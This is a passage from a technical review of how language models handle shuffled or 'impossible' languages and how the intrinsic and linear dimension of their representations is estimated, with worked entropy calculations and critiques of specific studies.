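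| Random order, after splitting | ly tall dog feeds the nurse wool a | The tokens and length of each sentence | Word order and many of the words themselves |
| Random order of word groups (here pairs) | nurse feeds dog a woolly the tall | Order within each group | Order of the groups |
| Random draw from the whole corpus | of dog the and ran the blue | Word frequencies | Which words occur together |
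| One fixed order for each sentence length | tall dog the a nurse woolly feeds | All the information, for anyone who knows the rule | Closeness of related words |
| Fixed order within short windows (here three words) | nurse the tall woolly feeds a dog | All the information, and rough position | Order of close neighbours |
| Odd-numbered words first, then even-numbered | the nurse a dog tall feeds woolly | All the information, and order within each half | Contact between neighbours |
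| Full reversal | dog woolly a feeds nurse tall the | All the information, and contact between neighbours | Direction |

A random shuffle draws a new order for every sentence, so nobody can undo it with certainty. The last four shuffles follow a rule, and reversing that rule recovers the original text.

### What a random order costs

A sentence from Lee and colleagues' longest template has 17 words, which can be arranged in 17! ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁴ orders. Specifying one order picked at random takes log₂(17!) ≈ 48 bits, or 45.8 bits after correcting for the three interchangeable occurrences of "the". A compressor has to store these bits too, although they record only the outcome of the shuffle. Shuffled text is therefore harder to compress than the original, even though shuffling adds no meaning and often removes some.

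How much a shuffle loses depends on whether the words alone reveal their original order:

entropy of shuffled text = entropy of original + bits for the random order − bits of the original that are lost

A language with just two sentences, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", each with probability 1/2, has an entropy of 1 bit per sentence. Shuffling the words makes all six orders equally likely, which raises the entropy to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits per sentence, but the shuffled sentences contain no information about who chased whom.

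Shuffling the template's sentences, by contrast, loses no information if no word is on two lists, because someone who knows the lists can put every word back in its slot. Shuffling raises the entropy of the uncoupled corpus from 67.7 to 113.5 bits per sentence, and that of the k = 4 corpus, the most tightly coupled, from 16.9 to 62.7 bits. The shuffled k = 4 corpus therefore has almost as much entropy as the unshuffled uncoupled one. Coupled words still occur in the same sentence after shuffling, though usually not side by side.

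A shuffle that follows a fixed, reversible rule adds no entropy, because each original sentence becomes exactly one new sentence with the same probability. It may still make the text harder to predict from nearby words. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, measure this with m-local entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token for a reader who remembers only the previous m − 1 tokens:

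H_m = −Σ P(c) Σ P(y | c) log₂ P(y | c)

The first sum runs over all contexts c of m − 1 tokens, and the second over all possible next tokens y.

Suppose every sentence consists of "red wine" or "green tea" followed by "hot soup" or "cold fish", chosen at random. Each sentence carries 2 bits of information, one for each choice. Putting the odd-numbered words first turns "red wine hot soup" into "red hot wine soup". A reader who remembers every earlier word still faces only 2 bits of uncertainty, because "red hot" determines "wine soup". But a reader who remembers only the previous word can't tell whether "wine" or "tea" follows "hot", or whether "soup" or "fish" follows "wine", so the uncertainty rises from 2 bits to 4.

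Someya and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on an English corpus and on several reversibly shuffled versions of it. The models did worse as local entropy rose, even though total entropy stayed the same. The same relationship held for languages generated by random finite automata, so it wasn't specific to English or to these shuffles. Researchers therefore have to rule out local predictability as the cause before they attribute a model's trouble with shuffled text to the loss of phrases.

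### Training on shuffled text

Shuffling the input of a trained model is a different experiment from training a model on shuffled text. A model trained on ordinary text has already learned normal word order, and shuffled sentences are unlike almost everything in its training data. Any change in its representations, which the section on pretrained models examines, may come from the lost structure or from the unfamiliar input. When a model is trained on shuffled text, the input is no longer unfamiliar, and the experiment measures how much the model can learn without word order.

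The best-known experiment of the second kind dates from 2021, when the leading models for language-understanding tasks were still masked-word models such as BERT. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained several copies of RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model of this type, on books and Wikipedia. For some copies, they used sentences with their words shuffled. They then fine-tuned every copy (trained it further) on examples of each test task, with the words in normal order.

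The table gives the average loss in accuracy across the tasks, relative to the ordinary model, and the accuracy on one task, PAWS. In PAWS, the model has to decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. For example, "the nurse called the chemist" and "the chemist called the nurse" have different meanings.

| Pretraining text | Average loss (points) | PAWS accuracy (%) |
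|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 94.5 |
| Shuffled groups of four words | 1.3 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled pairs | 2.0 | 93.5 |
| Shuffled single words | 3.3 | 89.7 |
| Words drawn from the whole corpus | 18 | 58.6 |
| Ordinary, but no position information | 18 | 57.2 |
| No pretraining | 21 | 56.6 |

Models kept most of the benefit of pretraining when the training text lost its word order, but hardly any when it lost the usual co-occurrence of words. Sinha and colleagues concluded that these models succeeded largely because of statistics about which words occur together. They acknowledged that the tasks might be too easy, and that fine-tuning might teach a model whatever word order it needs.

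The researchers' results on syntax depended on how they tested for it. When they trained probes to recover syntax from the models' representations, the models pretrained on shuffled text sometimes scored nearly as well as the ordinary one. But those models did worse than the ordinary one on syntax tests that used the models' own predictions, with no trained probe. A high probe score was therefore weak evidence that a model had learned syntax from its pretraining text.

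### How word order leaks through

In the table, the models trained on shuffled text did far better than the one with no position information, which is puzzling if word order in shuffled text is useless. A masked-word model processes all its tokens at once and gets their order only from a position vector added to each one. The models trained on shuffled text had evidently learned to use these vectors.

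Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, gave the models ordinary sentences and trained a linear probe to tell which of two words came first. With 10,000 training examples, the probe was 80 per cent accurate on the ordinary model, 72 per cent on the one trained on shuffled words, and 50 per cent, no better than guessing, on the one without position vectors. Because position vectors put the answer into the input, the probe shows that position information reaches the last layer, but not that the model has learned which word orders are normal in English.

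More informative are the three ways in which they found that traces of the original order survive shuffling:

- **Pieces of words.** Sinha and colleagues shuffled words before splitting them into tokens. "Wool" and "ly" therefore stayed together, which taught the models that adjacent positions are related.
- **Chance.** In a random order of N words, any given word has a 1/N chance of keeping the same right-hand neighbour. That is 6 per cent for a 17-word sentence but 20 per cent for a five-word one.
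- **Sentence length.** Short and long sentences tend to contain different words, partly because they come from different kinds of text. "Thank", for example, is common in short formulas such as "thank you". Position 30 exists only in long sentences, so a position says something about which words are likely there.

To test the last explanation, Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on randomly drawn words. When they used the same word frequencies for all sentences, the position vectors showed no pattern. When they used different frequencies for short and long sentences, a pattern appeared, although the text had never had any word order. Shuffling after words are split into tokens closes the first leak but not the other two. Making every sentence the same length, as Lee and colleagues' template does, closes the third.

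Ravishankar and colleagues also gave the models harder tasks. The model trained on shuffled words lost only 1.75 points on average on two of them, but 8.1 on the others. One of the tasks is to work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", which requires knowing who explained the theory to whom. So fine-tuning on normal text didn't fully make up for what the models had missed in pretraining. A probe for grammatical links between words also came closer to matching its accuracy on the ordinary model when the linked words were adjacent than when they were further apart, which fits the idea that the leaks mostly teach local order.

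The training task may also explain why masked-word models depend so little on word order. In *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) used sentences from an artificial context-free grammar so that they could calculate the correct probabilities for a missing word both with and without knowing the order of the other words. The two sets of probabilities were nearly the same when one word was missing. The difference grew as more words were missing, and a model without position vectors did increasingly worse than models with them.

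In the 17-word template, for example, if one noun or adjective is missing, the remaining words reveal which list it came from, whatever their order. If two are missing, the remaining words reveal both lists but not which blank belongs to which, which adds 1 bit of uncertainty for each blank. Lasri and colleagues' grammar has a fixed word order, and they don't extend their conclusion to languages with freer order. Their result also doesn't apply directly to left-to-right models, which predict each word without access to the words after it.

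### The "impossible languages" dispute

Research on left-to-right models trained on shuffled text has mostly concerned a 2023 claim by the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors, who wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal ease. If so, the success of such programs would reveal little about why human languages are the way they are.

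Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by altering an English corpus of about 100 million words and training GPT-2 small from scratch five times on each version. In some versions, they shuffled the tokens of each sentence, at random or by a fixed rule. In some, they reversed all or part of each sentence. In others, they placed a marker for singular or plural four tokens or four words after the verb instead of directly after it, so the model had to count.

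Ordinary English had lower perplexity than any of the shuffled versions throughout training. Random shuffles had the highest, followed by shuffles that used a fixed order for each sentence length, then by those that used a fixed order within windows of ten, five and three tokens. Reversed text was much closer to its control, and the counting languages differed very little from theirs. In the counting languages, the models learned to expect the marker in the right place, but less strongly than when it directly followed the verb.

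Kallini and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations, which differed less. For the counting languages and their control, they used activation patching to trace where the models represented whether the subject was singular or plural. In every version, this information was first at the subject and then, from about the third layer, at the last token before the marker. The models differed mainly in how early in training this mechanism became reliable. Linear probes that classified phrases by type, such as noun phrase or verb phrase, also did about equally well on most of the reversed, counting and control models. A language can evidently be harder to learn without producing noticeably different representations of phrases.

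The perplexity ranking is also an imperfect measure of how hard each language is to learn, because even a perfect learner would have a higher perplexity on randomly shuffled text, whose order is unpredictable. Only the fixed-rule versions, whose total entropy equals that of English, can show that one language is harder for the model to learn than another. Kallini and colleagues attribute the difference to information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to be close together, and later experiments by Someya and colleagues support this.

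### Other languages, other results

Attempts to repeat the finding in other languages have had mixed results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages and on fixed-rule shuffles and reversals of each. The real language had lower average perplexity than its altered versions in every comparison but one, Italian with each successive pair of tokens swapped, where the difference was not significant. For French, Italian and Portuguese, the advantage of the real language shrank or disappeared later in training.

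Perplexity distinguished real from altered text even less clearly across different languages. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexities than English shuffled in windows of three tokens. A classifier that used perplexity to separate real from altered languages reached an F1 score of only 0.75.

Yang and colleagues then rearranged only the words within noun phrases, in four languages, using one fixed order in each version of the text. This produced sentences such as "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot." Perplexity fell below that of the original text, even for orders that no known language uses, though the fall was significant only for English. Yang and colleagues suggest that a strict order lowers the entropy of the text by removing the small variations found in real speech. If so, the lower perplexity would mean that the altered language is more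 predictable, not necessarily that it suits the model better. In a second test, however, models trained on the two orders that no known language uses preferred the word order they were trained on less consistently than models trained on the real text did.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared nine languages with six altered versions of each and found no overall preference for the real languages. The model learned the real language more easily in 28 of the 54 comparisons, almost exactly what chance would give (p = 0.892). Results varied greatly by type of change. The real language was easier in eight of nine comparisons with a version that exchanged neighbouring tokens, but in only two of nine with full reversal, and two of nine with a version that exchanged only the first and third tokens of each sentence. The last change is so slight that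 a large difference would be surprising, yet the overall count gives it the same weight as a complete reordering.

The two groups also split text into tokens differently and used different training texts and learning-rate schedules. Ziv and colleagues concede that such choices could reverse the result, but argue that a measure of what is humanly possible shouldn't depend on them. Architecture may matter as well. In Wang and Ma (2026), *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, GPT-2 models had more trouble with reversed English than with normal English, while LSTMs handled the two about equally well, but each condition had only one training run.

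### What the altered languages compare

The main criticism of these studies is that the altered languages may not differ from the controls in the type of rule they use. Many linguists hold that human grammars use rules about phrases and never rules about counting words. In *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, Hunter (2025) argues that a confound in Kallini and colleagues' most significant comparison undermines their conclusion. The control language places a marker directly after the verb, but this rule can also be described by counting, with the marker zero words away. The control and counting languages therefore differ in how far the marker is from the verb, but not clearly in whether the rule refers to phrases.

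Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that the languages hardest for GPT-2 to learn are just more complicated. Randomly shuffled sentences have no order to learn, and a shuffle with a separate order for each sentence length amounts to many languages. Yang and colleagues mention that a left-to-right model also can't determine which of these orders applies until the sentence ends, because the order depends on the sentence's length. Bowers and Mitchell put more weight on the altered languages that models learned almost as easily as English, such as partly reversed text, which in their view show that models lack human biases.

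They were responding to Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), which cites these experiments as evidence that transformers have inductive biases suited to human language. An inductive bias is a tendency to favour one generalisation over another when the data fit both. Futrell and Mahowald's reply to their critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), cites a 2003 experiment in which people learned an "impossible" variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. If people can also learn such a language, a model's success with one doesn't distinguish it from them.

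In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose treating both a model's successes and its failures as clues to its biases. Researchers could then change the model, for example by limiting its memory for distant words, and test whether it separates real from altered languages more clearly.

These experiments support only a limited conclusion about what models represent. GPT-2 usually learns faster when words that predict each other are close together. This could help it learn phrases, because the words of a phrase are usually close together, but a model that tracked only nearby words would also learn faster from such text. A better test would compare two languages with equal total and local entropy, only one of which has rules that depend on phrases. Synthetic grammars suit this test because researchers can calculate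 or closely estimate both entropies.

### Larger models

All these studies used small models. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, extended the comparison to Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They conclude that large models can master impossible languages as long as the shuffle is reversible, because such models rely on meaning more than on grammar. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5, with the increase over ordinary English in brackets:

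| Parameters | Ordinary English | Fixed order for each length | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.71 | 3.30 (+21.8%) | 3.62 (+33.6%) |
| 1.5 billion | 2.64 | 3.23 (+22.3%) | 3.57 (+35.2%) |
| 3 billion | 2.59 | 3.17 (+22.4%) | 3.54 (+36.7%) |
| 7 billion | 2.49 | 3.05 (+22.5%) | 3.47 (+39.4%) |
| 14 billion | 2.47 | 2.89 (+17.0%) | 3.44 (+39.3%) |

The gap for fixed-rule shuffles fell overall from 21.8 to 17.0 per cent, but it grew slightly between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and dropped only with the largest model. Milder changes produced smaller gaps. At 14 billion parameters, partial reversal raised perplexity by 2.9 per cent, and moving a marker four words along raised it by 1.2 per cent.

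Jia and colleagues attribute the growing gap for random shuffles to the meaning that these shuffles destroy. A simpler explanation is that better models predict ordinary English more accurately, partly by making better use of word order, but no model can predict a random order. Models therefore improve more on ordinary text than on shuffled text, and the gap widens.

The larger models had also learned English before the experiment began. Qwen2.5 had trained on about 18 trillion tokens, and Llama 3.2 on about 9 trillion, mostly in normal order. Jia and colleagues then fine-tuned them on altered English from a corpus of about 10 million words. The models could use what they knew about English and learn only how the words had moved, whereas Kallini and colleagues' models had to learn from scratch. The results may show that large pretrained models adapt well to rearranged English, which is a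 different ability from learning an impossible language. To separate the effect of size from that of pretraining, researchers would have to train models of several sizes from scratch on the same shuffled text.

Jia and colleagues also compare perplexities across model families, noting for example that Llama's are about a fifth of GPT-2's. But perplexity is calculated per token, and these families split text into different tokens. Suppose two models both give a sentence a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰. If one model splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 20, their perplexities are 2⁶ = 64 and 2³ = 8, even though they predicted the sentence equally well.

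Comparing percentage increases in perplexity doesn't solve the problem. If shuffling adds 10 bits to each model's total loss, perplexity rises by 100 per cent for the first model and by only 41 per cent for the second. Shuffling tokens also gives each model family a different language to learn, because their tokenizers split the text into different pieces. Bits per word or per character would allow a fairer comparison. Comparisons within the Qwen2.5 family avoid these problems because its models share one tokenizer.

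Even so, the Qwen2.5 perplexities for random shuffles are suspiciously low. Sentences in Kallini and colleagues' version of the same corpus average about ten words. A random order of ten different tokens has an entropy of log₂(10!) ÷ 10 ≈ 2.2 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of about 4.5 before counting any uncertainty about which words the sentence contains. The reported values are between 3.44 and 3.62. Short sentences and repeated words lower the minimum somewhat, but the reported perplexities may also include tokens that are trivial to predict, such as the padding added to short sentences. Including padding would lower every perplexity in the table and make the gaps look smaller than they are.

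## Measuring the dimension of a model's representations

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts altered text, but not how its representations of that text differ. To compare them, researchers can treat each sentence's vector as a point and study the cloud of points that thousands of sentences form. Lee and colleagues describe such clouds by their intrinsic dimension and their linear dimension. Both must be estimated from a sample, and the estimates can be wrong in several ways.

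### A curve in three-dimensional space

Points scattered along a coiled spring have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate each point. Their linear dimension is 3, because the spring doesn't fit on a flat sheet, so describing the points with straight axes takes three of them.

The gap can be much larger. The curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t) also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because t determines every coordinate, yet it varies equally along 100 perpendicular axes.

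Intrinsic dimension also depends on scale. Up close, the spring is a one-dimensional line. At a distance where neighbouring coils blur together, a tightly wound spring looks like the two-dimensional surface of a tube.

### Two nearest neighbours

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, the estimator that Lee and colleagues use. For each point, TwoNN computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and r₂ is the distance to the second nearest.

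Suppose the points around x are evenly scattered over a d-dimensional surface, at least as far as the second neighbour. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within that distance. The volume of a d-dimensional ball grows with the dth power of its radius, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/μ of x is (1/μ)^d. This is also the chance that the ratio exceeds μ. The probability of a ratio no larger than μ is therefore

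F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

The formula doesn't include the density of points, so it applies to both crowded and sparse regions. The median ratio is 2 in one dimension, 1.07 in 10 dimensions, and 1.014 in 50.

Differentiating F gives the probability density of a single ratio, d × μ^(−d−1). If the N ratios are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is N log d − (d + 1) Σ log μᵢ, where log is the natural logarithm. This is largest when

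d = N / Σ log μᵢ

For the four ratios 1.02, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.20, the logarithms are 0.020, 0.049, 0.095 and 0.182. They add up to 0.346, so the estimate is 4 / 0.346 ≈ 11.6.

A single large ratio can change the result considerably. If the last ratio were 2, the estimate would fall to 4.7. Facco and colleagues' own version fits a straight line to the same relationship and leaves out the largest 10 per cent of ratios. For 2,500 points from a distribution with many extreme values in 20 dimensions, leaving out those ratios raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. For a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the estimate was 2.01 either way.

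If the assumptions hold, the standard error is about d/√N, or 1 per cent of the estimate when N is 10,000. Estimates from repeated samples should therefore agree closely, but they would also agree if the assumptions were wrong and every estimate were off by the same amount.

### Larger neighbourhoods

Two neighbours may be too few when the data are noisy. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, generated 5,000 points along a spiral curve in three-dimensional space and added a little random noise. A single number determined each point's position along the curve, but TwoNN estimated a dimension of 2.99 because the noise dominated the distances between nearest neighbours.

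The maximum-likelihood estimator, which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, uses the k nearest neighbours. If T₁ to T_k are their distances from x, the estimate at x is

d(x) = (k − 1) / Σ log(T_k / Tᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k − 1

With k = 2, this is the TwoNN formula for a single point. The four ratios above would give separate estimates of 50.5, 20.5, 10.5 and 5.5, so an estimate from one pair of neighbours is nearly useless by itself. A larger k makes each estimate steadier but requires the points to be evenly scattered over a wider area. (This k is unrelated to the coupling factor.)

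GRIDE, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, compares each point's distance to its 2k-th nearest neighbour with its distance to its k-th. At k = 1 it is the same as TwoNN. For larger k there is no simple formula, so a computer searches for the dimension d that makes the observed ratios most probable. Researchers can double k repeatedly and look for a plateau, a range of neighbourhood sizes over which the estimate hardly changes. Noise tends to raise the estimate at smaller sizes, and the curvature of the surface or uneven density may distort it at larger ones.

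Researchers can run a similar check with TwoNN by thinning out the data, which moves the remaining neighbours further apart. But Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022) point out in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* that thinning adds statistical error. GRIDE avoids this added error by keeping all the points.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, ran the GRIDE check for every combination of model and corpus. They chose k by eye, usually about 32, and used the same value for every layer. Halving or doubling k changed the estimates very little. Lee and colleagues didn't use GRIDE, but they repeated their measurements with the maximum-likelihood estimator and got nearly identical results. This is only mildly reassuring, because the two methods make similar assumptions and can fail in the same cases.

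### One estimate per text

All these methods can produce a single estimate of dimension for a whole cloud of representations. A pointwise estimate instead gives the dimension near one text's representation, so researchers can relate it to that text's length, syntax or vocabulary.

In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) compared each text with a fixed reference set of 15,000 other excerpts, so a text's estimated dimension doesn't depend on which other texts are being studied. Their main estimator uses the angles and volumes of shapes formed by neighbouring points, and they checked the results with maximum likelihood and a third method.

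Small neighbourhoods gave unstable estimates, so Domenichelli and colleagues used the 1,000 nearest reference excerpts, a fifteenth of the whole set. They acknowledge that a stable estimate isn't necessarily local.

### Counting straight axes

Principal component analysis (PCA) measures linear dimension. It finds the straight axis along which the cloud varies most, then the perpendicular axis with the most remaining variance, and so on. If the variances along these axes are λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, the linear dimension with a 99 per cent cutoff is the smallest m for which

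(λ₁ + … + λ_m) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) ≥ 0.99

The participation ratio needs no cutoff:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

It equals n if n axes have equal variance and the rest have none. Unequal variances lower it. The table compares three clouds with 100 axes each:

| Variances | Axes for 99% | Axes for 99.9% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Each half the one before | 7 | 10 | 3 |
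| One of 10,000 and 99 of 1 | 1 | 90 | 1.02 |

A cloud's intrinsic dimension can't exceed its linear dimension if the linear dimension counts every axis with any variance, since a surface can't have more independent directions than the space that contains it. But it can exceed the participation ratio, which gives little weight to axes with low variance. In the last cloud, nearby points still differ along the 99 small axes, so the intrinsic dimension is 100 although the participation ratio is about 1.

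Lee and colleagues ran into this problem with coherent text, where the participation ratio was lower than the TwoNN estimate and the corresponding number of axes covered only 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. They reported the values but didn't interpret them. As the last row shows, a 99 per cent cutoff can also give a number below the intrinsic dimension, although it usually comes much closer to the full count of axes.

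The last row resembles a problem in language models, where a few coordinates of the activation vectors can be far larger than the rest. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, which has 768 coordinates, these "rogue dimensions" reduced the PCA count to fewer than 50 in the middle layers on shuffled text. A 99.9 per cent cutoff lessened the effect, but Lee and colleagues kept 99 per cent so that all models had the same cutoff.

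### Too few points

The number of points needed to cover a surface grows exponentially with its dimension. Suppose 10,000 points are evenly scattered through a 25-dimensional ball. The nearest neighbour of a point at the centre is typically about 70 per cent of the way to the edge, so even the smallest neighbourhood that contains another point extends most of the way across the ball. Around most other points, a neighbourhood of that size lies partly outside the ball, where there are no points.

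In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) tested TwoNN and maximum likelihood on samples of 5,000 points from balls of known dimension. Both methods underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension increased. In *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019) designed an estimator for such sparse samples. Domenichelli and colleagues used this estimator as their third method.

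Researchers often treat estimates as lower bounds for this reason, but noise can also make them too high. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports that TwoNN gave values roughly 2 to 18 times too high in a test with 500 noisy points on spheres of 1 to 8 dimensions. It estimated the dimension of a circle, which is 1, at 18.7.

A biased estimator can still rank corpora correctly if its bias is similar for all of them. Schulte and Rügamer doubt that the bias is similar across a model's layers. They prove that a map can't increase the intrinsic dimension if it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, which is true of a layer, at least for inputs of limited size. Yet estimates for language models typically rise in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates don't follow the true dimension even approximately, and suggest that the pattern reflects how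 evenly variance is spread over straight axes.

Their proof doesn't fully apply to last-token representations. It compares a layer's output with its entire input, but the last token's vector is only part of that input, and attention adds information from earlier positions. Before the first layer, all template sentences ending in "chemist" have the same last-token vector. Later layers can separate them, so the dimension of the set of last-token vectors could really increase. The objection is also weaker when researchers compare two corpora at the same layer, as Lee and colleagues do.

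### Points that don't form a surface

Strictly speaking, the intrinsic dimension of a language model's representations is zero. Schulte and Rügamer point out that there are only countably many possible texts, and a countable set of points has dimension zero. Lee and colleagues accept that their sentences don't lie on a continuous surface, and they interpret the estimate as the dimension a surface would have if the points had come from one.

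This interpretation is less convincing when the points are regularly spaced. *IdEst* (2026) describes 200 points placed at equal intervals along a helix. Neither TwoNN nor maximum likelihood finds the correct dimension of 1, and the TwoNN estimate grows without limit as more points are added. Most points have one neighbour on each side at nearly the same distance, so the ratio of the two distances is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0.

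Template sentences could produce similar ties. In Lee and colleagues' most tightly coupled corpus, each sentence consists of three blocks with 50 options each. In a sample of 10,000, a typical sentence has about 12 others that differ from it in only one block. If a model placed all the options for a block equally far apart and gave each block equal weight, these 12 would be equally distant from the sentence, so its two nearest neighbours would tie and the estimate would be infinite. Real models don't space the options so evenly, so the estimate is finite, but it depends on how the model arranges the options within each block as well as on the number of blocks.

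### Repeated sentences

If the program draws each sentence of the same corpus independently, about 390 of the 10,000 repeat an earlier one, and about 770 in total have an exact duplicate in the sample. The nearest neighbour of each of these 770 is at distance zero, so the ratio μᵢ = r₂/r₁ is infinite. Even one duplicate pair makes the formula N / Σ log μᵢ give a dimension of zero.

Tiny numerical differences between the twins wouldn't solve the problem. If twins were a millionth of the normal distance apart, each ratio would be about a million, with a logarithm of 13.8. In a cloud with an estimated dimension of 25 without these twins, the 770 large ratios would reduce the estimate to about 0.9.

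Lee and colleagues' estimates for this corpus are far above zero, so exact repeats can't have entered the simple formula unchanged. Leaving out the largest 10 per cent of ratios would remove the infinite values, but if the repeats still counted towards the total number of points, the line fit would give an estimate about a fifth too low. This error would affect the most tightly coupled corpus and hardly any of the others, so it would exaggerate the predicted effect of coupling. Removing duplicates before measuring avoids the problem, and Cheng and colleagues in effect did this by sampling distinct sequences without replacement.

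### A cloud of sentences or a cloud of tokens

"Intrinsic dimension" can describe two different sets of vectors. Lee and colleagues take one vector from each of 10,000 sentences, so their estimate describes how representations vary from sentence to sentence. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) uses the vectors of all the tokens in a single text, which gives each text its own value, describing how representations vary within it. Domenichelli and colleagues also compute one value per text, but they do so by comparing the text with other texts.

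Points from independently generated sentences are independent, but points from the tokens of a single text are not, because the tokens share a context and influence one another. A text also provides only as many points as it has tokens. Pedashenko and colleagues excluded texts of fewer than 150 tokens because estimates for short texts were unstable, so a 17-word template sentence would be much too short. The choice of estimator also mattered more than it did for Lee and colleagues. Pedashenko and colleagues compared four estimators and found that TwoNN agreed least with the others. They preferred a method based on how points join into clusters as the allowed distance between them grows.

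Results for one kind of cloud therefore don't carry over to the other. For instance, coupling changes which sentences occur together in a corpus but doesn't change any sentence's token cloud. Shuffling changes both kinds of cloud because it alters the sentences.

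## Coherent and shuffled sentences compared in pretrained models

Lee and colleagues compared eight corpora built from their 17-word template. Four contain coherent sentences, with coupling factors from k = 1 (no coupling) to k = 4. The other four contain the same sentences with the words in each sentence shuffled. For each corpus, the researchers drew five samples of 10,000 sentences and ran them through nine models: seven Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. At every layer, they measured the intrinsic dimension of the last-token representations with TwoNN and their linear dimension with PCA, using a 99 per cent cutoff.

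The researchers expected less coupling to raise both the intrinsic and the linear dimension, and shuffling to lower both because it removes the meanings that arise when words combine. Less coupling did raise both. Shuffling lowered the intrinsic dimension but raised the linear one, and the paper's main claim is based on this difference.

### Effects of coupling and shuffling

| Change to the corpus | Intrinsic dimension | Linear dimension |
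|---|---|---|
| Less coupling, coherent text | Rises clearly | Rises |
| Less coupling, shuffled text | Rises slightly | Rises slightly |
| Shuffling, same coupling | Falls | Rises |

The pattern held for Pythia, Llama and Mistral. The main exception was Pythia-160M, where shuffling lowered the linear dimension because of the model's rogue dimensions.

In coherent text, the intrinsic dimension fell by about 25 between k = 1 and k = 4, while the number of independent choices fell only from 12 to 3. The estimate therefore ranks the corpora correctly but doesn't count their degrees of freedom. Lee and colleagues come close to claiming that it does count them when they suggest that sufficiently capable models "recover the degrees of freedom" behind their inputs. They don't discuss this objection, which is an inference from their figures.

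The repeated sentences at k = 4 may account for a small part of the gap. Shuffling removes the repeats by putting the copies in different orders, so the repeats could widen the gap between coupling levels only in coherent text. But the estimates are in the tens, so an error of a fifth, as calculated in the previous section, would be only a few dimensions.

### Wider models

Larger Pythia models use longer vectors. On uncoupled coherent sentences, the average linear dimension rose by 0.46 for every coordinate added to the vector, and the average intrinsic dimension by 0.0023. At these rates, going from the 768 coordinates of Pythia-160M to the 5,120 of Pythia-12B would add about 2,000 linear dimensions but only about 10 intrinsic ones. Linear dimension rose more slowly on the most tightly coupled coherent corpus, by 0.36 per coordinate, and faster on the shuffled corpora, by 0.61 to 0.62.

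Lee and colleagues conclude that the intrinsic dimension is stable across model sizes. It is stable compared with the linear dimension, but an increase of ten is noticeable when the estimates are in the tens. For the coherent template sentences, the trend could be due to chance (p = 0.13 for k = 1). For 17-word excerpts from the Pile, the natural text Pythia was trained on, the trend was slightly weaker but much more consistent (r = 0.95). Cheng and colleagues also found a higher peak in larger Pythia models, with most of the increase between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

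Intrinsic dimension still grows far more slowly than width. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions mostly between 5 and 38 for models 768 to 4,096 coordinates wide, whatever their size or number of layers. The estimator may contribute to this stability, because estimates from a fixed number of points fall further below the true dimension as it rises. A real increase in larger models could therefore look smaller than it is.

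### Changes during training

Lee and colleagues also examined checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. On uncoupled coherent sentences, the intrinsic dimension dropped sharply just before step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, and then diverged between layers. Scores on standard benchmarks began to rise at about the same step.

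Lee and colleagues treat these scores as a sign that the models had begun to understand how meanings combine. The benchmarks cover science questions, logic, physical common sense, pronoun reference and predicting the last word of a passage. All of these draw on knowledge as well as composition, so the timing is indirect evidence at best. The fall in dimension also occurred on shuffled sentences and on text from the Pile, so it reflects a general change in the models rather than one specific to meaningful sentences.

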